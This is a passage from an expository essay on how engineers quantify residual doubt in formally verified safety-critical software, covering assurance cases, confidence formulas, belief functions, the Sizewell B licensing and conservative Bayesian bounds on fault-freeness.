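One of their examples is closer to the doubt that remains after a proof, because it concerns kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. A manufacturer has recorded 200 failures of a product, which fall into 5 kinds. The upper probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 5/200. If the 200 failures had fallen into 25 kinds, it would be 25/200, because a product that keeps failing in new ways will probably fail in more. But if an engineer names any two new kinds in advance, the upper probability that the next failure will be one of them is 2/200, whether the recorded failures fell into 5 kinds or 25. It stays at 2/200 for each pair, however many pairs the engineer lists.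 Single probabilities could not all be this high, because those of enough non-overlapping pairs would add up to more than 1.

Software under development does fail, and programmers repair it as they go. In *Combining imprecise Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimation for reliability growth models*, Utkin, Zatenko and Coolen (2009) proposed a way to predict how many runs will succeed before the next failure. They used a set of beta priors for the chance that a run fails, and a separate number for how much each repair helps. They estimated that number by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed record most probable. They warned that using sets of priors for every parameter might produce very wide intervals.

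Utkin and Coolen (2018), in *Imprecise probabilistic inference for software run reliability growth models*, give an example in which software fails after 10 runs, then after another 30, then after another 60. With s = 1, the expected number of runs before the next failure is between 58.5 and 87.8. They also tried the method on a well-known record of 26 software failures, treating each day as a run. The lower predictions were off by 8.2 days on average and the upper ones by 8.4, compared with 11.8 for a version of an older model that gives a single number. Over the first ten predictions, the average errors were 3.2, 3.5 and 5.2 days, respectively.

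These results support the predictions more than the intervals. Utkin and Coolen scored each end of the interval as a single forecast, on one data set and against one alternative. Their largest error came when the software went 91 days without a failure. The reported errors imply that the interval for the expected gap just before this was only 6.6 to 6.9 days. If the average gap were seven days, a gap of 91 days would have a probability of about one in a million. The interval was narrow because 23 failures had already occurred, and it did not allow for the possibility that the model was wrong.

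### Are the endpoints too precise?

Carr's complaint about sharp endpoints applies to these methods, since an upper limit of exactly 2/4,604 is as sharp as a probability of exactly 1/4,604. An assessor who is unsure which set is right might seem to need a set of sets, then a set of those, and so on. Bradley reports that Williamson thinks it more sensible to avoid this regress by using a single probability from the start.

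Bradley answers on practical grounds that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. A set can express the difference between a fair coin and an unknown one, which a single probability of heads cannot, and further levels would add difficulty for little benefit. This is a fair defence of sets as a tool, but it doesn't show that any particular endpoint is right.

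Walley's view of these sets provides a better answer. He thought that most of them record only some of the bets a person would accept. An upper probability of 0.00043 then means that the assessor is prepared to sell a failure ticket at that price, though she might accept less. The endpoint is a commitment, so it doesn't have to match an exact boundary in her mind or in the evidence. She can also round it up to 0.0005 and her evidence will still support it. A single probability can't be rounded safely in either direction, because it is her price for both buying and selling. If she raised it from 0.00022 to 0.0005, she would be offering to buy failure tickets for more than twice what she thinks they are worth.

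Rounding outwards adds few tests only when the requirement is loose. If a regulator demands an upper probability of 1 in 10,000, an assessor who cautiously chooses s = 2 instead of s = 1 has to run another 9,999 tests.

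## The case for stating confidence in words

Single probabilities and credal sets both require the assessor to turn her doubts into numbers. Some safety engineers think doubts should be investigated instead. If a reviewer suspects that the theorem about the reactor controller leaves out part of the restart procedure, she can write that down so that someone can check it, which nobody would know to do if she reported only a 3% probability of a specification error.

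Much of the doubt that remains after a proof concerns things that cannot be proved. Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, wrote that whether a specification does anything useful is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes him and adds that a proof or a test record alone cannot settle a safety question. Someone has to explain how the two fit together and why their assumptions will continue to hold.

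### Writing down the reasons for doubt

An assurance case sets out this explanation as a tree. The claim at the top might be that whenever the pressure passes 80 bar, at least one valve closes in time. It rests on narrower subclaims, and the lowest of these rest on evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a strict version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They require the subclaims in each step to guarantee the claim above them. If the subclaims only make that claim likely, Bloomfield and Rushby think that the reasoning is faulty or a subclaim is missing, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

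A formal proof enters the tree as evidence that the code satisfies its specification. Other subclaims have to cover the proof tools, the specification and the model. To judge what a piece of evidence E contributes to a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more probable E would be if C were true than if it were false. One measure of this, from wartime codebreaking, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

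Let E be the successful proof and C the claim that the controller responds to a second rise in pressure. The engineers' theorem covers only the first rise, so their proof would succeed whether C is true or false. P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are therefore equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the proof is no evidence for C.

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a particular part of the case. Suppose a reviewer attaches one to the claim that the specification is right, pointing out that the theorem doesn't cover a second rise. That claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree, now count as unsupported, but not as false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the engineers find the uncleared flag, they have to fix the code and prove a better theorem. They keep the defeater on file, with a note of what they changed, so later reviewers can see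 that someone has dealt with it.

Engineers can also refute a defeater. If a reviewer objects that the pipe to the pressure sensor could clog, the engineers might answer that the plant has a second sensor on a separate pipe, and that an alarm sounds when the readings differ. This answer is itself a defeater for the objection, and reviewers can challenge it in turn.

Some doubts remain after formal verification, such as whether the proof checker has an unknown bug. Developers may accept such a doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual concern, if they can show that the risk is below an agreed threshold. They also have to consider how small risks add up. If a person has to review the warnings that an analysis tool could not resolve, 10 might be acceptable, but not 100.

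### When to accept the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby end the search for doubts when the case is indefeasible, a standard they borrow from the philosophy of knowledge. A case is indefeasible when its developers have answered the credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining objection could change the decision. Known doubts may remain, but only if they would not change the decision.

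The assessor then gives the verdict in a sentence. A template from NCC Group (2024), the consultancy that includes Bloomfield's firm Adelard, begins "I judge the proposed system to be" and ends with a phrase such as "adequately safe". The sentence is vague, but a regulator can read the objections behind it and dispute the answer to any of them. A regulator who sees only a failure probability of 1 in 4,604 can't tell whether anyone considered a second rise in pressure.

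Reviewers can't answer an objection that nobody has raised. Before July 2026, a careful reviewer could easily have accepted the Lean kernel as sound. Confidence that no important doubt remains also varies in strength, and the word "indefeasible" doesn't indicate how strong it is.

The rule for accepting a residual concern reintroduces numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby define the concern's risk as the likelihood that the developers are wrong to accept it, combined with the worst consequence. For the reactor, that consequence is an explosion, so the likelihood has to be tiny. It is hard to see how anyone could show that it is tiny without at least a rough upper bound on the probability.

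### Calculating confidence from an argument

One compromise is to keep the tree, rate each piece of evidence, and use a formula to calculate confidence in the top claim. As Nešić (2021) describes it, the assessor can treat the claim as true if that confidence exceeds a set threshold.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives of it, and one uses weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. Two of the other three had no example they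 could reproduce, and the third's example was not suited to variation.

In six methods, good evidence for some claims could hide bad or missing evidence for others. In an example for one of these methods, a system has 21 hazards, and formal verification is the evidence that engineers have eliminated 20 of them. When all the proofs are good, the claim that every hazard is under control scores 0.801 for sufficiency. Graydon and Holloway then cut one proof's score from 0.8 to 0.05, meaning that it gives almost no support. The overall score fell only to 0.765, and the system was still acceptable under the method.

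Next, they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The overall score fell to 0.079 and the method rejected the system. Three of the 12 methods were this sensitive to how an analyst divides up the hazards.

Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When the analyst's confidence in the list was 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4%. A third method rates a computation by a weighted average of its scores for "specification correct" and "proof correct". With equal weights, a perfect proof of a useless specification would get half the maximum score.

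The evidence in favour of the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. Their ratings typically differed from the formula's by about one point, roughly as much as they differed from the students' own ratings of the same steps on another occasion. But the researchers had used the same data to tune the formula. After watching a presentation about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

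Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy until there is direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They did not show that unaided judgment works better. They propose testing the formulas by checking whether different people who assess the same argument reach similar conclusions. That test is a problem for verbal verdicts too, and so is the students' inconsistency.

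### Belief functions

Dempster–Shafer theory produces intervals. An expert divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, so she can leave some of it uncommitted. If she gives 0.7 to "the specification is right", 0.1 to "it is wrong" and 0.2 to "either", her belief that it is right is 0.7. The plausibility that it is right is one minus her belief that it is wrong, or 0.9. For a single expert, belief and plausibility behave like lower and upper probabilities.

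The theory combines sources using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights that two experts assign, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. If a second expert gives the same weights, the rule discards 14% of the total and produces an interval from about 0.90 to 0.94, which is more confident than either of the two fairly confident experts. The added confidence is reasonable if they reached their opinions independently, but if both relied on a design document that omitted restarts, the rule counts the same mistake twice.

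The example with 21 hazards comes from a Dempster–Shafer method. With one bad proof, the result as an interval is 0.77 to 0.86, and merging the 19 hazards changes it to 0.08 to 0.95. The narrow interval does not show that one of the proofs is nearly worthless. An interval from a bad rule for combining evidence is no safer than a single number from the same rule.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, by Jérémie Guiochet and two colleagues, proposed one of the 12 methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed. They found no counterexample to it, but only because it had no worked example to test. *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* later refined the calculation and the way analysts collect expert opinions. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) write out the logical relation between the evidence and the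 conclusion, put weights on each logical expression, and derive a formula from the weighted expressions. This makes the calculation's assumptions easier to see, but it doesn't provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for, which is evidence that the results are trustworthy.

Idmessaoud and his colleagues also offer a version without numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* gives a good reason to drop the numbers, which are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". If an expert says she is fairly confident and the software records 0.75, the extra precision comes from the software. But grades that can only be ranked are bad at showing how small doubts accumulate. If each of 100 warnings carries a "low" risk, the ranking alone cannot show whether the total is too high.

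### The role that remains for numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, blame these failures on methods that try to check an argument's logic, deal with objections and measure its strength all at once. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters and judged every subclaim true, so a case with a worthless proof should never reach the calculation.

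They also changed their formulas. Their earlier rules either multiplied the confidence in each subclaim or added up the doubts. They now recommend these rules only for special cases, because the resulting confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument. The new method uses a different formula for each way that subclaims can support a claim. Suppose three subclaims have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. If all three must be true and they are independent, confidence in the claim above is 0.612. If each is a separate line of evidence for the same claim, and their weaknesses are independent, it is 0.997. The assessor has to understand the argument to choose between these formulas, and the choice affects the result far more than small errors in the inputs do.

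Bloomfield and Rushby use the results to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide how much evidence to drop for less critical systems. In 2024 they wrote that the absolute values "carry little significance". When a regulator needs an actual failure probability, they recommend stating it in the top claim and arguing for it like any other claim. They accept that words can mislead, as "fair chance" did before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they point out that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

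Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to Graydon and Holloway depends on assessors rejecting weak subclaims in a logical check before calculating confidence, but the threshold for rejection is unclear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a claim that developers would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The assessors were only 48% confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated confidence in the whole claim as about 22%, but did not mention that a subclaim at 48% should have failed the logical check.

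### What words settled at Sizewell B

Bloomfield worked on how to assess protection software for the plant that became Sizewell B, where regulators relaxed the required probability of failure on demand from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts were divided over the original figure after considering evidence from testing, the quality of the production process and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The new figure was enough for the plant partly because the hardware backup could support a stronger claim than the software. The regulators accepted the new figure on qualitative evidence, including extensive static analysis.

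Verbal argument therefore stopped the licensee from making a claim that the evidence didn't support, and it produced a decision that all parties could act on. The decision also held up after the reactor was licensed, when engineers ran many tests that represented real operation and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

However, nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulators needed them to be. The figure changed because the plant turned out not to need such reliable software, so the change doesn't show how far the original claim had fallen short. Bishop and colleagues recall that at one stage people seemed to reason that they were "reasonably confident" of doing better than 1 in 10,000, so they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as the true value.

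Whether this is cautious depends on what "reasonably confident" means. If it means 99%, and the other 1% is the chance that the software never works, that chance alone adds 0.01 to the probability of failure, ten times the accepted figure. Bishop and colleagues developed a formal treatment of such claims because of this problem.

A British advisory group also discussed the problem after Sizewell B got its licence. Under British law, operators must already make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and some members suggested a matching duty to be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had done so. Nobody had adopted the idea by 2011. Instead, the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and another independent assessment to cover the tests. If these checks reveal a weakness in the production process, the licensee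 has to take measures aimed at that weakness. The principles that Bishop and colleagues quote set no level of confidence to be reached by the end of this work.

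## Worst-case bounds for software that may be free of faults

At Sizewell B, people were "reasonably confident" that the pfd was below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such confidence justifies treating 1 in 1,000 as the true value. Their method belongs to a family called conservative Bayesian inference, which updates every prior that fits an assessor's partial beliefs and gives the worst result for the claim.

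The assessor starts by stating only the beliefs she has evidence for, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005. The infinitely many distributions consistent with those beliefs form a credal set. In principle, she then uses Bayes' theorem to update each distribution on the test record and looks for the result that is worst for the controller. If even that result is acceptable, she can accept the controller without deciding which distribution is right. Mathematicians have proved for many such problems that the worst prior puts all its probability on a few points, so in practice a computer only has to find those points.

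It makes sense to ask an expert for few probability judgments. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) argues that people judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely finds out their true probability of failure on demand (pfd).

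Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior does not describe what the assessor believes. It may put all its probability on two values of the pfd, which she would find absurd. Her beliefs are the constraints she stated, and the worst prior fills in the rest as cautiously as possible.

### Starting from one belief

Suppose the assessor is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the pfd is no higher than y. Before any tests, the worst prior moves all the probability as far towards failure as her statement allows. It puts 1 − x at exactly y, and the remaining x at a pfd of 1, which means a controller that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

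(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

To claim 0.001 from y = 0.0001, an assessor's doubt x must be at most about 0.0009, so she must be at least about 99.91% confident. The Sizewell reasoning was therefore valid only if "reasonably confident" meant at least that level of confidence. The formula is symmetric in x and y, so the claim can never be smaller than the doubt. An assessor who is 99% confident cannot claim better than 1 in 100, however small her y.

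Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing, but it improves quickly once the controller has worked a few times. A single success rules out a pfd of 1, so the worst prior has to move the x to a lower value, z. As with the contaminated prior, the worst z is low enough to survive the tests fairly often but high enough to cause trouble later. After n successes, y has a weight of a = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n and z has a weight of b = x(1 − z)^n. The bound is the largest value that the weighted average

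(ay + bz) / (a + b)

can take for any z. With y = 0.0005 and 99% confidence, the bound starts at 0.010495. One success cuts it to 0.003011, and 50 successes cut it to 0.000573, with z at about 0.02. So most of the original bound came from the possibility of a controller that hardly ever works, which anyone could exclude in an afternoon.

Further tests barely lower the bound. It is still 0.000501 after 4,602 successes, and no number of tests can bring it below 0.0005, because the assessor's statement allows nearly all the probability to be at that value. She could add a second belief, such as her probability that the pfd is below one in a million. Bishop and colleagues doubt that she could do this well, because experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. They think an expert would be more comfortable saying that the system is simple, that its developers have formally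 verified it, and that they may have got it completely right.

### Adding a chance that there are no faults

That last statement is about fault-freeness, the kind of claim that a proof supports. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes the probability of fault-freeness as connecting the correctness that verifiers aim for with the reliability that a safety case needs. For the reactor controller, this is the probability that no error in the proof, specification or model could cause a safety failure.

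Let α be that probability. The assessor is still 99% confident that the pfd is no higher than 0.0005, but she also specifies how much of that 99% belongs to a pfd of exactly zero. Before any tests, this lowers the bound by only αy. It matters much more after some successful operation, as these worst-case probabilities of failure on the next demand show.

| Successful demands | No belief in fault-freeness | α = 10% | α = 50% | α = 90% |
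|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 1 | 0.003011 | 0.002961 | 0.002759 | 0.002558 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000521 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000423 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

With any α above zero, the bound keeps falling towards zero as the successes accumulate. However, the formula behind the table needs a correction for long records, because it places all the probability between 0 and 0.0005 at 0.0005. In the last column, this stops being the worst case at about 2,000 demands. By then a pfd of 0.0005 would probably have caused a failure, so the worst case places that probability at a somewhat lower pfd.

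The 99% belief also becomes almost irrelevant. After 4,602 successes, an assessor with α = 90% and no other belief has a worst-case probability of failure on the next demand of about 1 in 117,000. Adding the 99% belief lowers this only to 1 in 121,000. Both probabilities are higher than those obtained earlier from precise priors with the same α, as expected for a worst case.

Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask for α alone. They prove that the worst prior puts α at zero and everything else at a single pfd, q. After n successes, the probability of surviving the next m demands is

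[α + (1 − α)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)^n],

and the assessor looks for the q that makes it smallest.

Suppose the future period is as long as the past one, and let s = (1 − q)^n be the chance that a faulty controller would have passed. With α = 0.5, the formula becomes (1 + s²)/(1 + s), which has a minimum of about 0.83 at s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With α = 0.9, it becomes (9 + s²)/(9 + s), which is never below about 0.97. Strigini and Povyakalo's example is a safety system in a model of car. If the whole fleet has run for a year without a failure and α is 0.5, the probability of another such year is above 80%, whatever the pfd of a faulty system.

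A reactor places far fewer demands on its controller, about 20 in 40 years at a rate of one every two years. With α = 0.9 and 4,602 successful tests, the worst-case probability that the controller fails on any of those 20 demands is about 1 in 5,900.

If the future period of operation is much longer than the past one, the guarantee falls towards α but never below it. α also applies to any plant that can make the same range of demands, whereas the pfd depends on how often each demand occurs.

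Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the whole life of every aircraft of one type. Being 90% sure that the software has no catastrophic faults might satisfy the wording, since the chance that it never causes such a failure is then at least 90%. But if the other 10% included a 1% chance of catastrophe on each flight, the aircraft would be too dangerous to fly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that certifiers avoid this problem by looking only a little way ahead. Perhaps 1,000 test flights justify the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then justify the next six with a larger one. The paper offers this as an explanation of how certification already works, and proposes asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

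A single failure invalidates the argument, because it reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero, and a cautious assessor must then assume a high pfd. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a supposedly flawless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it until they have found the fault or shown that it is harmless.

### The worst prior changes with the claim

A prior that seems pessimistic before testing can lead to very optimistic conclusions afterwards. Suppose an assessor gives her controller a 0.5 probability of having no faults and assumes that a faulty controller always fails. This is the most pessimistic assumption she could make about a faulty controller, but a single success would make her certain that hers has no faults.

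The uniform distribution has the same defect in a milder form. If she spreads the other half of her belief evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1, then after 4,602 successes she would put the chance of any failure in the next 4,602 demands at about 1 in 9,200. The worst case is 17%, which comes from putting that half on a single pfd of about 1 in 5,200. At that pfd, a faulty controller has a 41% chance of passing the tests and a 59% chance of failing later. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise warns that an unrepresentative prior can make an assessment dangerously optimistic.

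The most dangerous pfd also depends on what the assessor wants to know. The answers below assume α = 0.9 and 4,602 successful tests.

| Claim | Worst pfd for a faulty controller | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| The next demand fails | about 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 117,000 |
| The next 4,602 demands all succeed | about 1 in 6,400 | 97.4% |
| The pfd is below 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| The controller has no faults | as close to zero as possible | 90% |

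Salako and Muhammad call conservatism "relative, not absolute". A bound that is conservative for one claim can be useless or unsafe for another, so the assessor needs to calculate a new bound for each claim.

In the aviation example, multiplying worst-case probabilities gives a bound too low to be useful. If each period of operation is as long as all the earlier ones together, the worst-case probability of surviving it is 97.4%. After 1,000 test flights, sixteen such periods would bring the total to about 65 million flights. Multiplying the sixteen figures gives 65%, but the chance of surviving all sixteen periods is at least 90%. The product is too low because each figure assumes a different faulty system.

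The opposite mistake is more serious, and Bishop and colleagues made it. They took the prior that makes failure on the next demand most likely, used it to calculate the probability of fault-freeness after the tests, and called that figure conservative too. For a prior probability of fault-freeness α = 50%, 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005 and 1,000 successful tests, they reported 62%. Under the prior that is worst for fault-freeness, the figure is 50.2%.

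### Can anyone justify a probability of fault-freeness?

The last row of the table is awkward for the whole approach. It says that 4,602 successful tests have taught the assessor nothing, in the worst case, about whether the controller has faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, examined the problem directly. Given α and a probability x that the pfd is above y, the worst-case probability of fault-freeness after n successes is

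α / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n].

If the prior probability that a controller has no faults is α = 0.5, and there is 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001, then 100,000 successful tests raise the worst-case probability that it has no faults from 0.5 to 0.505. More tests would add almost nothing, because a pfd above 0.001 has already been practically ruled out and the tests cannot distinguish a controller without faults from one whose faults almost never cause a failure.

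Zhao and colleagues tried to draw stronger conclusions from the tests by removing priors that no reasonable assessor would hold. Someone might believe there is a 50% chance of no faults, but hardly a 20% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.1234. They therefore rejected priors that give positive probability to any single value other than zero. For illustration, they also restricted the rest of the prior to the beta family. Neither step helped much, because a beta density can still rise without limit near zero. The same assessor's worst case climbed only when they excluded distributions of that shape, reaching 0.78 after 10,000 successes and 0.96 after 100,000.

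Zhao and colleagues rightly insist that the assessor must remove such priors before seeing the test results, and they admit that a regulator could reasonably reject the beta family. Removing these priors creates a further difficulty for verified software. Proof tends to eliminate the faults that show up often, so any fault that survives it quite likely needs rare circumstances, like a second rise in pressure without a restart. The removed priors are the ones that give this possibility the most weight.

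In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) later proposed to stop separating software that has no faults from software that almost never fails. They call software "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is so small that it will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of no failures if its pfd is about 1 in 10,000. For its owner, that is nearly as good as having no faults. But the threshold depends on the length of service, so the claim no longer covers an unlimited future.

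Another source of evidence is the developer's record with similar products. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that the same team and methods might have produced. The probability that the program has no faults is then the share of those programs that have none. In one example, an assessor begins with a 5% doubt that this share is at least 90%, and also states one belief about how often the process produces faulty programs that pass their tests. When she takes into account that ten earlier products have worked without failure, her worst-case doubt rises to 5.7%.

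This happens because her statements specify too little. They allow a development process whose products all pass their tests even though slightly fewer than 90% are free of faults, and they do not require her to consider a process that usually produces fault-free software. Each successful product therefore wrongly lends the most support to the first process.

With more detailed beliefs, including a firm upper limit on the share of faulty programs that pass, ten products can reduce the doubt from 5% to 2.1%, and 50 can reduce it to 0.05%. In a simpler version of the model, going from 10 to 50 products helped far more than testing each of the ten a hundred times as long. Zhao and colleagues concede that few companies will have 50 similar products. AI may change that, since a single project has already verified code in 123 libraries, though libraries that do different jobs are not similar in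 the required sense, and the same AI error could affect many of them.

The result is also very sensitive to the upper limit on the share of faulty programs that pass every test. Zhao and colleagues imagine a negotiation in which the company's doubt falls to 0.05% and the regulator's falls from 10% to 0.12%. If the regulator's limit is 9.8% instead of 0.98%, the regulator's doubt ends at 11%. Nobody can observe this share directly, because a faulty program that passes looks just like a good one.

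Neither model takes the proof itself as an input. In 2015, Zhao and colleagues called formal verification an especially attractive source of evidence, but said it did not fit readily into their analysis. They suggested that an assessor use it informally when choosing α. Strigini and Povyakalo mention a more systematic method, which is to estimate how many faults a program has before verification and what share of them verification catches. That requires knowing how many faults earlier programs really had, which is also uncertain, so the most influential number in these bounds remains a judgement.

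### Combining a verified system with an ordinary one

Even a modest probability of fault-freeness is valuable if the plant has a second protection system. Suppose the owner adds a larger controller with many extra functions. It is too complex to be free of faults, but tests support a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Either controller can shut the plant down. For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove that

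probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the large controller's pfd and p_B is the probability that the small, verified one has any fault. If p_B is 0.1, the pair fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

The derivation uses the worst case for the small controller, in which any fault makes it fail every time the large one does. The pair then fails only if the large controller fails on this demand and the small one is faulty. Once p_A and p_B are known, these two events are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

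Engineers cannot multiply the pfds of two ordinary controllers in this way. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the other, even if separate teams wrote them. Experiments have confirmed that the programs' failures are not independent. Fault-freeness avoids this problem because a fault-free program handles every demand correctly. Littlewood and Rushby note that the argument would not work with "has a valid proof" in place of "is fault-free", since the specification may be wrong.

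The worst-case assumption about the small controller can make an assessor overconfident after the large controller fails. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, confirms that the assumption is conservative as long as neither controller fails. But suppose the large controller fails on a demand and the small one works. Under the assumption, a faulty small controller would have failed too, so the assessor has to conclude that the small controller has no faults and that the pair will never fail. The assumption is therefore safe for calculating the first bound, but an assessor should not use it to learn from the failures of one controller.

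Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If the large controller fails a test because its developers misread a safety requirement, the developers of the small one may have misread it too. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2013 result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that holds however the doubts are connected. If an assessor is 99% confident that p_A is below 0.001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.1, she can be at least 94% confident that the pair's pfd is below 0.0001.

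This is less reassuring when the plant's safety case needs a single probability. In the worst case, the 1% doubt about the large controller falls entirely within the 5% doubt about the small one, and the probability that both fail on the next demand is about 1.01%. The formula for a single belief gives a bound of 1.10% for the large controller alone, so adding the small, verified controller lowers the worst-case bound by less than a tenth. Successful operation would lower both figures, as before.

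Littlewood and Rushby prefer to represent everything the two controllers share with one number, C, the probability of a common fault that defeats both. If C accounts for all the dependence between the doubts about the two controllers, the bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A is the assessor's probability that the large controller fails on the next demand and P_B is the assessor's probability that the small one has a fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a lower figure for common causes. In the example, that raises the bound only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000.

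However, C depends on the plant. If both controllers read the pressure through the same thin pipe, C has to include the probability that the pipe is clogged when the pressure rises. If the assessor puts this probability at 1 in 1,000, the bound becomes at least 1.1 in 1,000. Even a perfect proof of the small controller would then reduce the bound by only about a tenth.

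## Adding up doubt about the proof, the specification and the model

To calculate worst-case bounds, the assessor needs a probability that the controller has no faults. One way to get it is to bound the probabilities of error in the proof, the specification and the model separately. A compiler specialist can judge the risk of a proof error, and an engineer who knows the plant can judge whether the model fits it, but probably nobody knows how these doubts are related.

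The probability that at least one error exists cannot be smaller than the probability of any single one. It also cannot exceed the sum of all three, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. If the errors have lower bounds l₁, l₂ and l₃ and upper bounds u₁, u₂ and u₃, then

max(l₁, l₂, l₃) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ min(1, u₁ + u₂ + u₃).

*Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* traces these inequalities to George Boole and credits Maurice Fréchet with showing that they are the best possible when we know only the probabilities of the individual events.

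As an invented example, suppose the assessor puts the probability of a proof error between 0 and 0.0001, of a specification error between 0.01 and 0.1, and of a model error between 0.02 and 0.2. The probability of at least one error is then between 0.02 and 0.3001. It is 0.02 if each error has its lowest probability and the specification is wrong only when the model is wrong. It is 0.3001 if each error has its highest probability and no two errors occur together.

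If the assessor knew that the errors were independent, the interval would be 0.030 to 0.280, which is only slightly narrower. Most of the width of the reactor's interval therefore comes from ignorance about each error on its own. For the two valves, dropping the assumption of independence raised the highest probability that both stick from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Dependence has much less effect on the probability that at least one of several events happens than on the probability that all of them do, because the sum of three probabilities is never more than three times the largest.

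Some knowledge of how errors overlap can lower the upper bound. If one faulty hazard analysis could spoil both the specification and the model, the assessor might put the probability that both are wrong at 0.05 or more. The upper bound then falls to 0.2501, because errors that tend to occur together leave more cases with no error. Three errors have only eight combinations, so a computer can find the exact bounds immediately. With many errors and partial knowledge of their overlaps, finding the best interval is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

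In this example, a perfect proof checker would lower the combined upper bound only from 0.3001 to 0.3, whereas a review that halved the upper bound for model error would lower the combined bound to 0.2001.

### From an error to a failure

An error does not always cause a failure. For example, the theorem about the controller might leave out a second rise in pressure that the programmer handled correctly anyway. The probability that the controller has a dangerous fault is therefore at most 0.3001 and could be zero, because every error might be harmless. The lower bound of 0.02 applies only to the probability that an error exists.

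To bound the probability of failure, the assessor also needs to know how often each error would cause one. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be upper bounds on the probability that the controller fails on the next demand if the corresponding error exists. Then

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + u₃h₃,

however the errors depend on each other. The next table uses more invented numbers. It assumes that a proof error could make the controller fail every time, that a specification error matters on at most 1 demand in 100, and that a model error matters on at most 1 in 1,000.

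| | Probability that the error exists | Highest probability of failure if it exists | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof error | 0 to 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Specification error | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Model error | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| All three | 0.02 to 0.3001 | | 0.0013 |

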